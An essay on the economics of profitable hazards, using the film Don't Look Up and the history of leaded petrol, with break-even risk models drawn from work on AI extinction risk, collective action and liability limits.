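# When a Danger Becomes Profitable: How Economic Value Undermines Cooperation to Avert a Catastrophe

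## The comet in Don't Look Up and the problem it poses

A society may know of a danger long before it strikes and still do little about it. Economists usually explain this by saying that prevention takes money now and everyone hopes somebody else will pay. A different problem arises when the danger itself is worth money, because those who could remove it would lose something by doing so and may decide to leave it in place. A *profitable hazard* is a danger whose continued existence or growth brings someone income or advantage. *Mitigation* is any action that lowers the chance or the size of the harm, including delay and restraint as well as rockets and sea walls.

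Adam McKay's comedy *Don't Look Up* (2021) offers an unusually clear example of a danger that becomes profitable. Kate Dibiasky, a doctoral student, discovers a comet, and her supervisor, Randall Mindy, calculates that it will hit the Earth in about six months and wipe out humanity. President Janie Orlean puts them off until she needs a distraction from a scandal, then launches a mission to deflect the comet with nuclear weapons. The launch succeeds, but she recalls the rockets in mid-flight because Peter Isherwell, one of her biggest donors and the head of a technology company called BASH, has found that the comet holds minerals worth about $140 trillion. BASH proposes to break the comet into 30 pieces and recover them from the ocean, using technology that no outside scientist has reviewed. Russia, India and China prepare their own deflection mission, but their spacecraft explodes at takeoff.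 BASH's attempt also fails, and the comet hits the Earth.

Accounts of the comet's value differ. The screenwriting site Save the Cat, the wiki TV Tropes and a *Movie Review* posted on the forum LessWrong all give $140 trillion. Mother Jones' *If You Think "Don't Look Up" Is Just an Allegory About Climate* puts Isherwell's find at $32 trillion, but that figure is for the materials that go into phones and computers, so it may be a narrower count. The larger figure roughly equals the world's annual economic output, adjusted for price differences between countries. That much ore arriving at once would lower its own price, so the comet would actually be worth less, though still an enormous amount.

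McKay meant the comet to stand for climate change. Slow Boring's *"Don't Look Up" and the cinema of existential risk* points out that the fit is loose, because cutting emissions requires people to make sacrifices now for others, mostly later and in other countries, while defence against comets involves no complicated trade-off. That is true of the film's first half, but the comet's minerals then introduce a trade-off. The *Movie Review* on LessWrong treats the story as two films, one in which a muddled society manages to organise itself and deflects a worthless comet, and a sequel in which the same society faces a valuable one and dies. The review rightly warns against drawing lessons from fiction, since a satire is no evidence of how governments behave. But the plot works well as a thought experiment because the comet, the rockets and the president stay the same while only the comet's value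 changes.

### The parts of the pattern

A profitable hazard requires a danger, someone able to avert it, and a benefit that lasts only as long as the danger does. It also requires someone who receives that benefit and someone who bears the loss if things go wrong. In the film, the danger is the comet, and the United States government is able to avert it. The benefit goes mainly to BASH, then to a president who depends on donations from its chief executive, and to a lesser extent to the voters promised jobs by the mining plan. Nearly everybody would bear the loss, except about 2,000 people, including Isherwell and Orlean, who have places on a spaceship.

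The problem arises mainly because the comet's benefit is tied to its danger. Valuable asteroids and comets don't always pose this problem. Mother Jones cites Martin Elvis, an astrophysicist at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, who expects a virtuous cycle in which interest in mining them funds the search for them, and finding them makes everyone safer. If BASH could deflect the comet first and mine it later, Isherwell would have good reason to support the nuclear mission. But in the film, deflecting the comet means losing its ore. BASH does intend to prevent the catastrophe, but its plan works only if the comet stays on course, and each day of waiting leaves less time to try anything else.

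### Some terms from economics and game theory

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. A factory that dumps its dye into a river saves the price of a filter, but the fishermen downstream catch fewer fish. Isherwell's venture has the same structure on a larger scale, since BASH would receive the profits while people who own no part of it bear most of the risk.

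A *public good* is something that benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Tyler Cowen's example in *Public Goods* is a fireworks show, which the neighbours can watch from their windows without a ticket. One person's enjoyment doesn't reduce another's. In their economics textbook, Cowen and Tabarrok observe that shielding 7 billion people from an asteroid costs no more than shielding 1 million.

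*Free riding* means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. The textbook chapter *Public Goods and the Tragedy of the Commons* discusses why people spend $100 on jeans and nothing on asteroid deflection. A person who spends $100 on jeans gets the jeans, but one person's $100 won't change whether the asteroid hits.

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no single party gains by changing its own. For example, if everyone drives on the left, nobody gains by switching alone to the right. Everyone driving on the right is also an equilibrium. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it.

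In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose two crews fish the same lake. If both hold back, each earns 3; if both fish hard, each earns 2; if only one fishes hard, that crew earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each crew earns more by fishing hard, whether the other holds back (4 against 3) or fishes hard (2 against 1), so both fish hard and earn 2 instead of 3.

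In an *assurance game*, each player does best by cooperating if the others cooperate, so the outcome depends on trust. The example becomes an assurance game if a crew that fishes hard alone earns 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because buyers shun it. Each crew then does best by holding back if the other holds back, but still does best by fishing hard if the other fishes hard, so there are two equilibria. Anomaly (2015) describes people in this position, who decline to contribute to a public good because they lack assurance that enough others will contribute.

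Both games can produce a *collective action problem*, a situation in which each party's best choice leads to a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. In the example, the games differ in the reward for not cooperating when others do, and a profitable danger can raise that reward.

None of this yet explains why a profitable hazard differs from ordinary neglect. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture on why societies spend so little on their own survival, puts the ordinary case as an inequality. Write M for the amount of mitigation, MSB for its marginal social benefit (what a little more of it is worth to everyone) and MPB for its marginal private benefit (what that same addition is worth to the party deciding whether to pay):

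MSB(M) > MPB(M)

A purely self-interested party stops paying once MPB drops below the cost, well before society as a whole would want it to stop. But MPB is still positive, so the party wants the danger gone and would be pleased if someone else removed it.

Now let g be the income that the party loses with each additional unit of mitigation. Its own return from that unit falls from MPB(M) to MPB(M) − g. If g is small, the party does somewhat less than it otherwise would. If g is larger than MPB(M), the party wants less mitigation even when mitigation costs nothing. An offer to remove the danger free of charge would therefore distinguish a free rider, who would accept, from someone with a mining claim on the comet, who would refuse and might well pay to stop the launch.

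### Three failures in one story

Much of what goes wrong in *Don't Look Up* is misjudgment of the risk. Physics World notes that some characters seize on the chance of impact being 99.78% and not 100%. According to Save the Cat's summary, 23% of the population believes the comet is a hoax by the later part of the film. Orlean's early doubts are less silly than they look. She has sat through many meetings about the end of the world, and it is reasonable to have other astronomers check an orbit before preparing for extinction. Better information can correct a wrong estimate, and Orlean does act once the astronomers confirm the orbit, though partly because her polls are dreadful.

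Better information would have done little to prevent the recall of the rockets. By then the White House accepts that the comet is real and has already launched the mission, and the scientists have put its chance of success at 81%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Movie Review*, Orlean cancels the mission because she does not want to offend a campaign donor. This is *capture*, in which those who profit from a danger control the decision about it, either directly or through an official who needs them. The remedy is to change who decides or what the deciders stand to gain.

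Capture and misjudgment are hard to separate in practice, because whoever controls the decision tends to control the measurement too. The Nobel laureates who vouch for BASH's plan work for BASH. Mindy, who becomes National Science Advisor, appears in advertisements telling the public that all is well. When he finally asks Isherwell whether the explosives might go off out of sync, he loses his influence, and the explosives later do go off out of sync. So the estimate is wrong in both halves of the film, but for a different reason in the second, when people who could have corrected it had jobs to lose.

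Capture also does not require a cynic. Mother Jones reads Isherwell as a true believer who expects the comet's metals to end poverty and takes offence when Mindy calls him a businessman. That reading seems better, and more worrying. If Isherwell knew that the plan would fail, he would have no reason to try it, since the ore is worth nothing to him on a dead planet. He has to think that the risk is small, and the prospect of $140 trillion gives him a strong motive to think so. The recall could be defended as a gamble that would be sensible for some prize and some risk. Any such bet has a break-even risk, but that risk depends on who shares in the winnings, and the people who stood to lose most had no say.

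A failure to cooperate is a different problem, in which several parties each hold part of the solution and the danger goes unaddressed because each does better by holding back. This can happen even when every party judges the risk correctly and answers honestly to its own public. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions are the standard example, since a country that cuts alone pays the full cost and gets a small part of the benefit. The parties can solve the problem only if a treaty, a penalty or trust built up over time changes what each can expect from the others.

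### Why the recall is mainly capture

How much cooperation a public good needs depends on how individual efforts combine. In the early 1980s the economist Jack Hirshleifer separated "summation" goods, which depend on everyone's combined effort, from "best-shot" goods, which one party can supply alone. The Richmond Fed cites emission cuts as a summation good and asteroid defence as a best-shot good, since a single successful interception protects everybody. In *Why Cooperate?*, Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, makes a similar distinction. In AI Impacts' (2016) summary of the scheme, climate change calls for "aggregate effort" and a large asteroid for a "single best effort".

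That distinction also resolves an apparent conflict with the story about the jeans. One person's $100 makes no difference to an asteroid, so individuals acting alone buy no protection. A large country, however, can pay for the whole mission, and saving its own population is worth far more to it than the mission costs, even if no other country contributes. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* considers an asteroid due in 25 years and concludes that the money would certainly be found and that technical feasibility would be the only real constraint.

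*Don't Look Up* shows that this confidence assumes the capable country has nothing to gain from the asteroid. A review of Barrett's book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, makes a more guarded claim, that single-best-effort goods arise where one nation has the ability and, "to a lesser extent", the incentive to supply them. Orlean's government keeps the ability throughout but loses the incentive in an afternoon.

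Free riding cannot explain the recall. The United States needed nobody's consent or money. It had already built and launched the rockets, so stopping would save little, and no other country was about to do the job in its place. Of the three failures, only capture explains why Orlean gave up a mission already under way so that a donor would not lose his ore.

Russia, India and China made their own attempt to stop the comet. Orlean and Isherwell had shut them out of the mining deal, so they had no profit to lose and every reason to want the comet gone. A best-shot good needs only one provider that is both able and willing, so the capture of one government should not matter if another can act. These three states were willing, but they started late and their only spacecraft blew up. The most capable country had withdrawn, and the dispute over the comet's minerals had made rivals of governments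 that might have pooled their rockets.

This exposes a weakness in best-shot goods. While a strong provider is at work, a second mission looks like waste, so other countries can sensibly leave the job to the first, but they are then badly placed if it finds a reason to stop. The *Movie Review* on LessWrong faults the scientists for not pressing for backup plans before anyone knew whether the first would work, and the film's own number supports the complaint. A mission with an 81% chance of success fails 19% of the time, while two independent missions with the same odds both fail less than 4% of the time. A second mission would have helped protect against bad engineering, and also against capture if another government had run it.

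If Orlean had offered Moscow, Delhi and Beijing a share of the minerals, they too would have had something to lose from a successful deflection, and perhaps no one would have launched at all. An agreement among states doesn't protect anyone if it is an agreement to divide the proceeds of the danger. But the governments might also have considered the odds and the risk to their own populations, and refused. The film doesn't show which they would have chosen. Their choice would depend on the size of the prize, who within each country would receive it, and how much of the loss would reach the people deciding. When does a benefit from a danger stop a group from averting it, if the group would otherwise have done so?

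## When a gamble on a dangerous thing is worth taking

Leaving a profitable danger in place is sometimes reasonable. Waterworks store chlorine to disinfect drinking water, although a large leak could kill people nearby, and most of those people would still accept that risk to avoid cholera. To tell when profit has blocked mitigation that should have happened, we need to know what a sensible decision-maker would have done. Economists usually imagine a single planner who adds up all gains and losses, regardless of who receives them.

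Suppose that a gamble ends in disaster with probability p. Write B for the gain if all goes well and L for the loss if it does not, both compared with refusing the gamble. Taking it is worthwhile on average if

(1 − p)B > pL

The two sides are equal at the break-even probability, which is the highest chance of disaster that the planner would accept:

p* = B/(B + L)

If the loss would be as large as the gain, p* is 50%. If the loss would be 99 times as large, p* is 1%.

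For the comet in *Don't Look Up*, B is the $140 trillion of minerals. L requires a price on human lives, and people reveal such prices, callous as they may sound, whenever they pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. American government agencies routinely use figures of $10 million or more, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). At $10 million each, 8 billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, about 570 times the value of the ore, and p* is about 0.17%. People in poorer countries can afford to pay less to avoid the same risk, and at a lower figure of $1 million per life, p* is about 1.7%. Both values of p* are probably too high, because B ignores the fall in the ore's price and L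 leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

A threshold of 0.17% would be hard for a new technology to meet. From a record of trials alone, engineers would need about 1,700 successes and no failures to be 95% confident that the chance of failure was that low, and BASH had only one comet.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Ore is only money, whereas some dangerous technologies might also make people live longer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much that matters. In his first model, an AI raises consumption per person by a fraction g each year but has a probability δ each year of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). The planner should stop when

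v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c)

Here u(c) is the welfare a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) is the extra welfare from consuming a little more. So v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. Running the AI for another year adds g to consumption and causes an expected loss of life worth δ × v(c). As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v(c) rises until another year of growth is no longer worth the risk.

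How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which describes how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. If γ is 2, welfare can't rise above a fixed limit, however much people consume. Jones assumes 10% growth a year, a deliberately generous figure, and a 1% annual risk of extinction, which he calls "completely made up". With γ at 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and humanity faces a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, falls to 5, which is already below 6, so the planner never starts.

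Jones's second model has a single risk at the start, followed by lasting benefits. If U₀ is expected welfare without the AI and U₁ is welfare with it when all goes well, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − U₀/U₁. This is the comet formula with L = U₀ and B = U₁ − U₀. In the model, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for different benefits.

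| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because welfare is already near its ceiling. Halving the death rate raises it to 29%. The gain from longer lives and the loss from extinction are both measured in years of life, so the ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't limit this trade-off. Unless γ is close to 1, justifying a large risk of extinction therefore requires the prospect of longer lives, not just greater wealth.

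The planner can also take a gamble and pay to make it safer. Jones (2025) assumes that AI development will go ahead and calculates how much to spend on reducing the risk. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. In the main case, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, even if people care nothing for future generations. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

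Nobody knows how well such spending would work, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the main assumptions drawn at random. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very small or money could do little to reduce it. The results seem to support spending something much more strongly than they support any particular amount.

### When refusing is also dangerous

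The break-even formula assumes that refusing the gamble is safe, but in the film it isn't. Rejecting BASH's plan in favour of the nuclear mission still leaves a 19% chance that everyone dies. If refusal carries a risk q of the same disaster, the highest acceptable risk rises from p* to q + (1 − q)p*. For the comet, that is about 19.1%, so the $140 trillion of ore justifies only about 0.14 percentage points of extra risk. Mining therefore makes sense only if it is almost as safe as the nuclear mission.

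*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies a similar point to technology as a whole. It uses the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. If existing technologies such as nuclear weapons already make that rate positive, halting progress leaves it positive forever, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. At 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage. It also makes people richer and more willing to pay for safety, so under good policy the hazard rate first rises and then falls, which the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

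In their illustrative simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in roughly 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high.

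But their argument gives little support to any one dangerous project. It concerns progress in general, and mainly the danger of having a technology. When the danger comes from developing the technology, faster progress can raise or lower the total risk, and stopping altogether is safest. Mining the comet is a single dangerous step of this second kind, and taking it sooner wouldn't shorten anyone's exposure to any danger. Their planner also spends more on safety as society gets richer, which a government might not do when the danger is profitable. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that fear of falling behind a rival can drive dangerous spending at any level of wealth.

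In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies the point to individual lives. He compares launching superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if ageing no longer raised their risk of death. A launch then raises life expectancy as long as its chance of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the threshold falls to 33%.

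The 97% applies only to a choice between now and never. A patient who expects a better surgeon next year may wait, and so may a planner. Let m₀ be the annual death rate today, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the chance of disaster. Rearranging Bostrom's solution shows that the planner should launch once the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

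With no safety progress, this gives 97% again. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the planner waits until the risk is down to about 19%. If research halves the risk each year, the planner waits until it is a little over 3%. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone facing a 50% risk and progress of 10% a year should wait 9.4 years. Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest once the actual system exists, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly before using it widely. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

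Nobody has measured r, but the economist Li Gan shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that much depends on it. In Gan's scenario, which is based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The developer can instead devote all its computing power to safety research for a time, then develop the AI as before. Even if that research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can keep the monthly risk below Gan's ceiling without delaying development by more than a year.

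### What the formula leaves out

Extinction would also prevent the lives of people not yet born. Jones counts only one future generation, as large as the present population, and values each life at twice the remaining life of a middle-aged American. That triples L and cuts the comet's break-even risk to about 0.06%. Some philosophers would count all possible future generations, which would bring the break-even risk close to zero. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that governments following this reasoning would reduce the risk of extinction even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive now, so democracies cannot base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more than governments do to reduce the risk.

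The future may also be shorter than such calculations assume, as the philosopher David Thorstad argues in work described in Harris's *Summary* (2023). If every century carried a 20% risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last only about five centuries, so surviving this one would be worth less than it seems. Counting future people also doesn't always favour caution. When Jones lowers the discount rate and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because later generations would live longer too.

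Discounting means giving less weight to gains and losses the later they come. It barely affects the comet gamble, since the ore and the impact would arrive together. If the ore came now and the impact a century later, a discount rate of 3% a year would shrink L to about a twentieth and raise the break-even risk from 0.17% to about 3.3%. In Bostrom's model the danger is immediate and most of the gain lies centuries ahead, so the same rate can make the gamble less attractive. With a 50% risk, no safety progress and no improvement in the quality of life, it changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes how the risk of extinction itself makes people impatient and so weakens their reasons to prevent it. A planner who has already counted p should not discount the future for the same risk again.

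Consent is a harder problem, which the comparison with surgery hides because a patient decides only for himself. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so it undercuts economists' common defence of adding up gains and losses, which is that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. People would also accept different levels of risk. In Jones's first model with γ at 2, the average American would accept an annual risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes half as much would accept 4%. Bostrom likewise expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain most from an early launch. But a favourable calculation of someone's life expectancy doesn't show that they have agreed to the gamble. The statistician Olle Haggstrom, writing at 58 in *Full speed ahead*, says he finds Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

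It seems reasonable to require that the people exposed to a gamble have a real say in it and can expect to benefit. A gamble that fails this requirement may still produce a net gain, but it wrongs the people who bear the risk. Requiring everyone's agreement would go too far, since it would forbid aeroplanes from flying over houses.

The formula also needs a value for p, which is often little more than a guess. For a single gamble, the planner should use the average of the plausible values, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the planner sees a 90% chance that BASH's plan has a 0.01% risk of killing everyone and a 10% chance that the risk is 5%. The average is about 0.5%, which is three times the break-even risk, even though the most likely value is far below break-even. Under this kind of uncertainty, tests can be very valuable if a bad result would stop the project.

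The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that deep uncertainty can make the expected cost of a catastrophe infinite. In a standard model, as consumption approaches zero, the value of each remaining unit grows like e^(γz), where z is the size of the loss on a logarithmic scale. If z follows a bell curve of known width, the probability of large losses falls faster than this value grows, and the expected cost stays finite. But when people have to estimate the width from limited data, the probability has a "fat tail", which means it falls only like a power of z, such as 1/z⁵. Because e^(γz)/z⁵ grows without limit, society should then be willing to give up almost everything for protection.

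William Nordhaus replied that the infinity comes from assuming that consumption becomes infinitely valuable near zero. On that assumption, society would spend trillions to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting. People accept small risks of death for money or convenience, so the value they place on staying alive is finite. With a finite L, the break-even formula still works. Nordhaus seems right about the infinity, but Weitzman's warning still matters in practice. When L is huge, the answer can depend mostly on the worst estimates of p that cannot be ruled out, which are the ones people know least about.

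### When accepting the danger becomes a failure

Accepting a danger for profit is therefore not in itself a failure, but it is one if the average estimate of p exceeds the break-even probability after the planner has counted everyone's gains and losses and the dangers of refusing. Taking a worthwhile gamble is also a failure if the planner neglects a cheap way to make it safer. Reducing p by Δp is worth Δp × (B + L), so the planner should adopt any measure, including a delay, that costs less than that. If each life is valued at $10 million, reducing the comet's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about $80 trillion.

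Each decision-maker has its own gain, b, and loss, l, and therefore its own break-even probability, b/(b + l). In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that a risk of a few percent from advanced AI could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept more, even if they value their own survival. A company that can lose no more than its assets may accept more still. Profit leads to a bad gamble when p is above B/(B + L) but below the b/(b + l) of whoever makes the decision.

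## Why those who profit outweigh those at risk

People with much to gain from a danger and little to lose will accept gambles that are bad for everyone else. They often get their way even in countries with courts, newspapers and elections, where those at risk usually far outnumber them. The few who profit find it easier to organise, can lose no more than they own, and tend to believe that the danger is small.

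Leaded petrol is a good case because a familiar poison suddenly became profitable. People had known since Roman times that lead was harmful, but nobody had a reason to burn it in cars until 9 December 1921, when researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking. Knocking happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment, and it limits an engine's power. According to Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, a cent's worth of the additive treated a gallon. In 1923 Thomas Midgley, who ran GM's fuel research, calculated that the company could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

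By then GM had received several warnings. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), quote a chemistry professor, William Mansfield Clark, who wrote to the US Public Health Service in October 1922 about "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to linger near the ground on busy streets. Before sales began in February 1923, the Surgeon General, the head of that service, asked about safety, and Midgley replied that the question had received serious thought but nobody had done experiments.

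### A few large winners and many small losers

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson disputed the common assumption that people who share an interest will act on it. Lobbying is a public good for everyone who shares the interest, so the members of a large group tend to free ride. In a small group, one member may gain enough to pay the whole bill. If the group as a whole stands to gain V, a member's share of that gain is s, and the campaign costs C, that member will pay for it alone whenever

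sV > C

Suppose that a $1 million campaign will decide whether leaded petrol stays on sale for another year. A company entitled to a third of the $36 million profit would gain $12 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign by itself. Now suppose that the lead does $1 billion of damage, about 28 times the profit, spread evenly over the 115 million Americans alive at the time. Each of them would lose less than $9, so none of them would spend $1 million to prevent that loss.

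Lobbying records from Olson's time fit this reasoning. Of 1,247 organisations that reported lobbying the US Congress in the late 1940s, 825 represented business, and many trade associations had fewer than 20 members. Olson calls a large company with its own political interest a "group of one", which has no free riders to worry about. By contrast, he described consumers, taxpayers and some other groups as suffering in silence.

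A discovery can create a lobby where none existed, because the size of each member's gain decides who organises. Before December 1921 no company had a financial reason to defend lead in petrol. By August 1924 GM, its part-owner DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey had set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell it. A jointly owned company is a convenient way to share the cost of lobbying. The people who would breathe the exhaust were no easier to organise than before. Similarly, in *Don't Look Up*, nobody lobbies against deflecting the comet until Isherwell learns that it contains valuable minerals.

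Large groups sometimes win, and Olson's theory allows for it. According to Econlib's biography of him, he argued that organisers must find incentives for people to join. The American Farm Bureau, for example, attracted farmers partly by giving its members privileged access to government agricultural advisers. Its membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, and Olson thinks the main reason was a rule that limited this favouritism. In a 1971 appendix, he also discusses "political entrepreneurs", such as politicians who champion an unorganised group because its members have votes. Narrow lobbies are also strongest on narrow questions, and he notes that American business as a whole failed to stop progressive taxation.

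The opponents of leaded petrol were also winning for a few months. In the last week of October 1924, five workers died at Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, some of them in straitjackets. Another 35 of the 49 men there suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, puts the deaths across all the plants at 17 or more. The story made front pages around the world, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel. In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference of industry, labour and public health experts, and Ethyl suspended sales at the end of it.

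Reporters and a small labour group, the Workers' Health Bureau, had done much of the work that no ordinary citizen had reason to pay for. But most of the publicity concerned the dead workers, and it faded once the deaths stopped. The companies still had $36 million a year at stake, and they were selling again in 1926. The scattered people at risk could win temporarily while the harm was shocking and easy to see, but they had no organisation to keep watch for the next 40 years.

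### Losses that stop at bankruptcy

Even if victims organise, sue and win, a company can pay them only what it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell examines how this limit changes behaviour before an accident. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may likewise build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

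Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, L the loss to the victims and y the company's assets. Society does best if the company chooses x to minimise

x + p(x)L

But an accident costs the company no more than y. If y is smaller than L and the company cares only about its average return, it minimises

x + p(x)y

A company that could cause more damage than it can pay for takes only the care that would be right for a smaller accident. Suppose a $1 million safety device would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 2%. The device is worth buying because it prevents $10 million of expected damage. But a company with $60 million in assets would reduce its own expected loss by only $600,000, so it won't buy the device.

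The same limit affects whether a company takes a gamble at all. Suppose that BASH, Isherwell's company in the film, has $1 trillion in assets and would keep all $140 trillion of the comet's ore. Its break-even probability of disaster is

b/(b + l) = 140/(140 + 1) ≈ 99.3%

At a 99% chance of disaster, BASH still has a 1% chance of gaining $140 trillion, which is worth $1.4 trillion on average. Its expected loss is $0.99 trillion, so the plan makes an average profit of about $0.4 trillion. A planner who counted everyone's lives would refuse any risk above 0.17%.

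This calculation counts only BASH's financial losses, but its owners would die as well. Valuing the lives of a million shareholders at $10 million each lowers the break-even probability only to about 93%. However, the $10 million figure comes from how people behave when risks are small. Hardly anyone would accept near-certain death for any sum, so real owners would stop at a much lower probability. A cap on losses therefore matters most when a disaster would spare the people who decide, or when, like Isherwell, they think they can escape.

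The choice of liability rule can also reduce the problem. The device example assumed strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing. Buying the device would then remove the company's whole expected liability, 3% of $60 million or $1.8 million, so it would be willing to pay $1 million for it. But a court has to know what proper care is. A careful company also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may take up an activity that does more harm than good.

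Voluntary insurance helps less than one might expect. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of insurance, 70% of the premium would cover losses that the victims would otherwise bear. Many people in that position will sensibly buy no insurance, which is one reason Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers making it compulsory.

Companies may also fear for their reputation, and a company with good prospects can lose future profits as well as its present assets. The owners of Ethyl had plenty of both to lose, and the Bayway deaths frightened them. Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, later recalled that they were "in a blue funk." They halted production for more than nine months and, according to Kovarik, then improved conditions in the plants. Concern about liability and reputation seems to have reduced the harm to workers.

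They had far less effect on the harm from exhaust. A refinery worker's death could be traced to an employer, but nobody could trace a heart attack or a child's poor schoolwork to a particular tank of petrol. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers whom nobody holds to account. Both kinds have too little reason to take care. If a company does $1 billion of harm but has only a 1% chance of paying for it, its expected bill is $10 million, however rich it is. Ethyl's owners were the second kind. GM and Standard Oil sold the company in 1962, more than a decade before the government began to restrict its product.

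### Belief follows interest

So far we have assumed that the people in charge know the risk and accept it, but in practice they often think it is small. One possible reason is *motivated reasoning*, the habit of accepting evidence for a welcome conclusion easily and demanding much more of evidence against it. It doesn't require lying, and people who do it generally feel they are being objective.

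Recruitment can have the same effect without changing anyone's mind. GM invited Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and an authority on poison gas, to study tetraethyl lead. He refused because he wanted more freedom than the company offered. Robert Kehoe, who regarded lead as a natural part of the human body, became Ethyl's medical director and dominated research on the subject until the 1960s.

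It is hard for outsiders to tell whether someone is sincere. After the Bayway deaths, Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters and told them he was taking no chance whatever, though a year earlier he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. He may have been lying, but a man who is only lying does not usually put the poison on his own hands. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, privately agreed with a colleague who wanted lead kept out of the human body, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". That sounds like an honest opinion, but he was also a paid consultant to Ethyl.

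Hayhurst's case shows how a private belief can create public doubt. His editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* reported "complete safety" for the public. The journal printed it unsigned, so readers took it for the view of the profession. Rosner (2026) compares this with an unsigned 1977 commentary in *The Lancet* that played down the dangers of cosmetic talc. *The Lancet* retracted it in 2026 after Rosner and Markowitz showed that its author was a paid consultant to Johnson & Johnson. Rosner testifies for plaintiffs in pollution lawsuits, so he has an interest of his own, but the retraction and the archived letters can be verified without relying on him.

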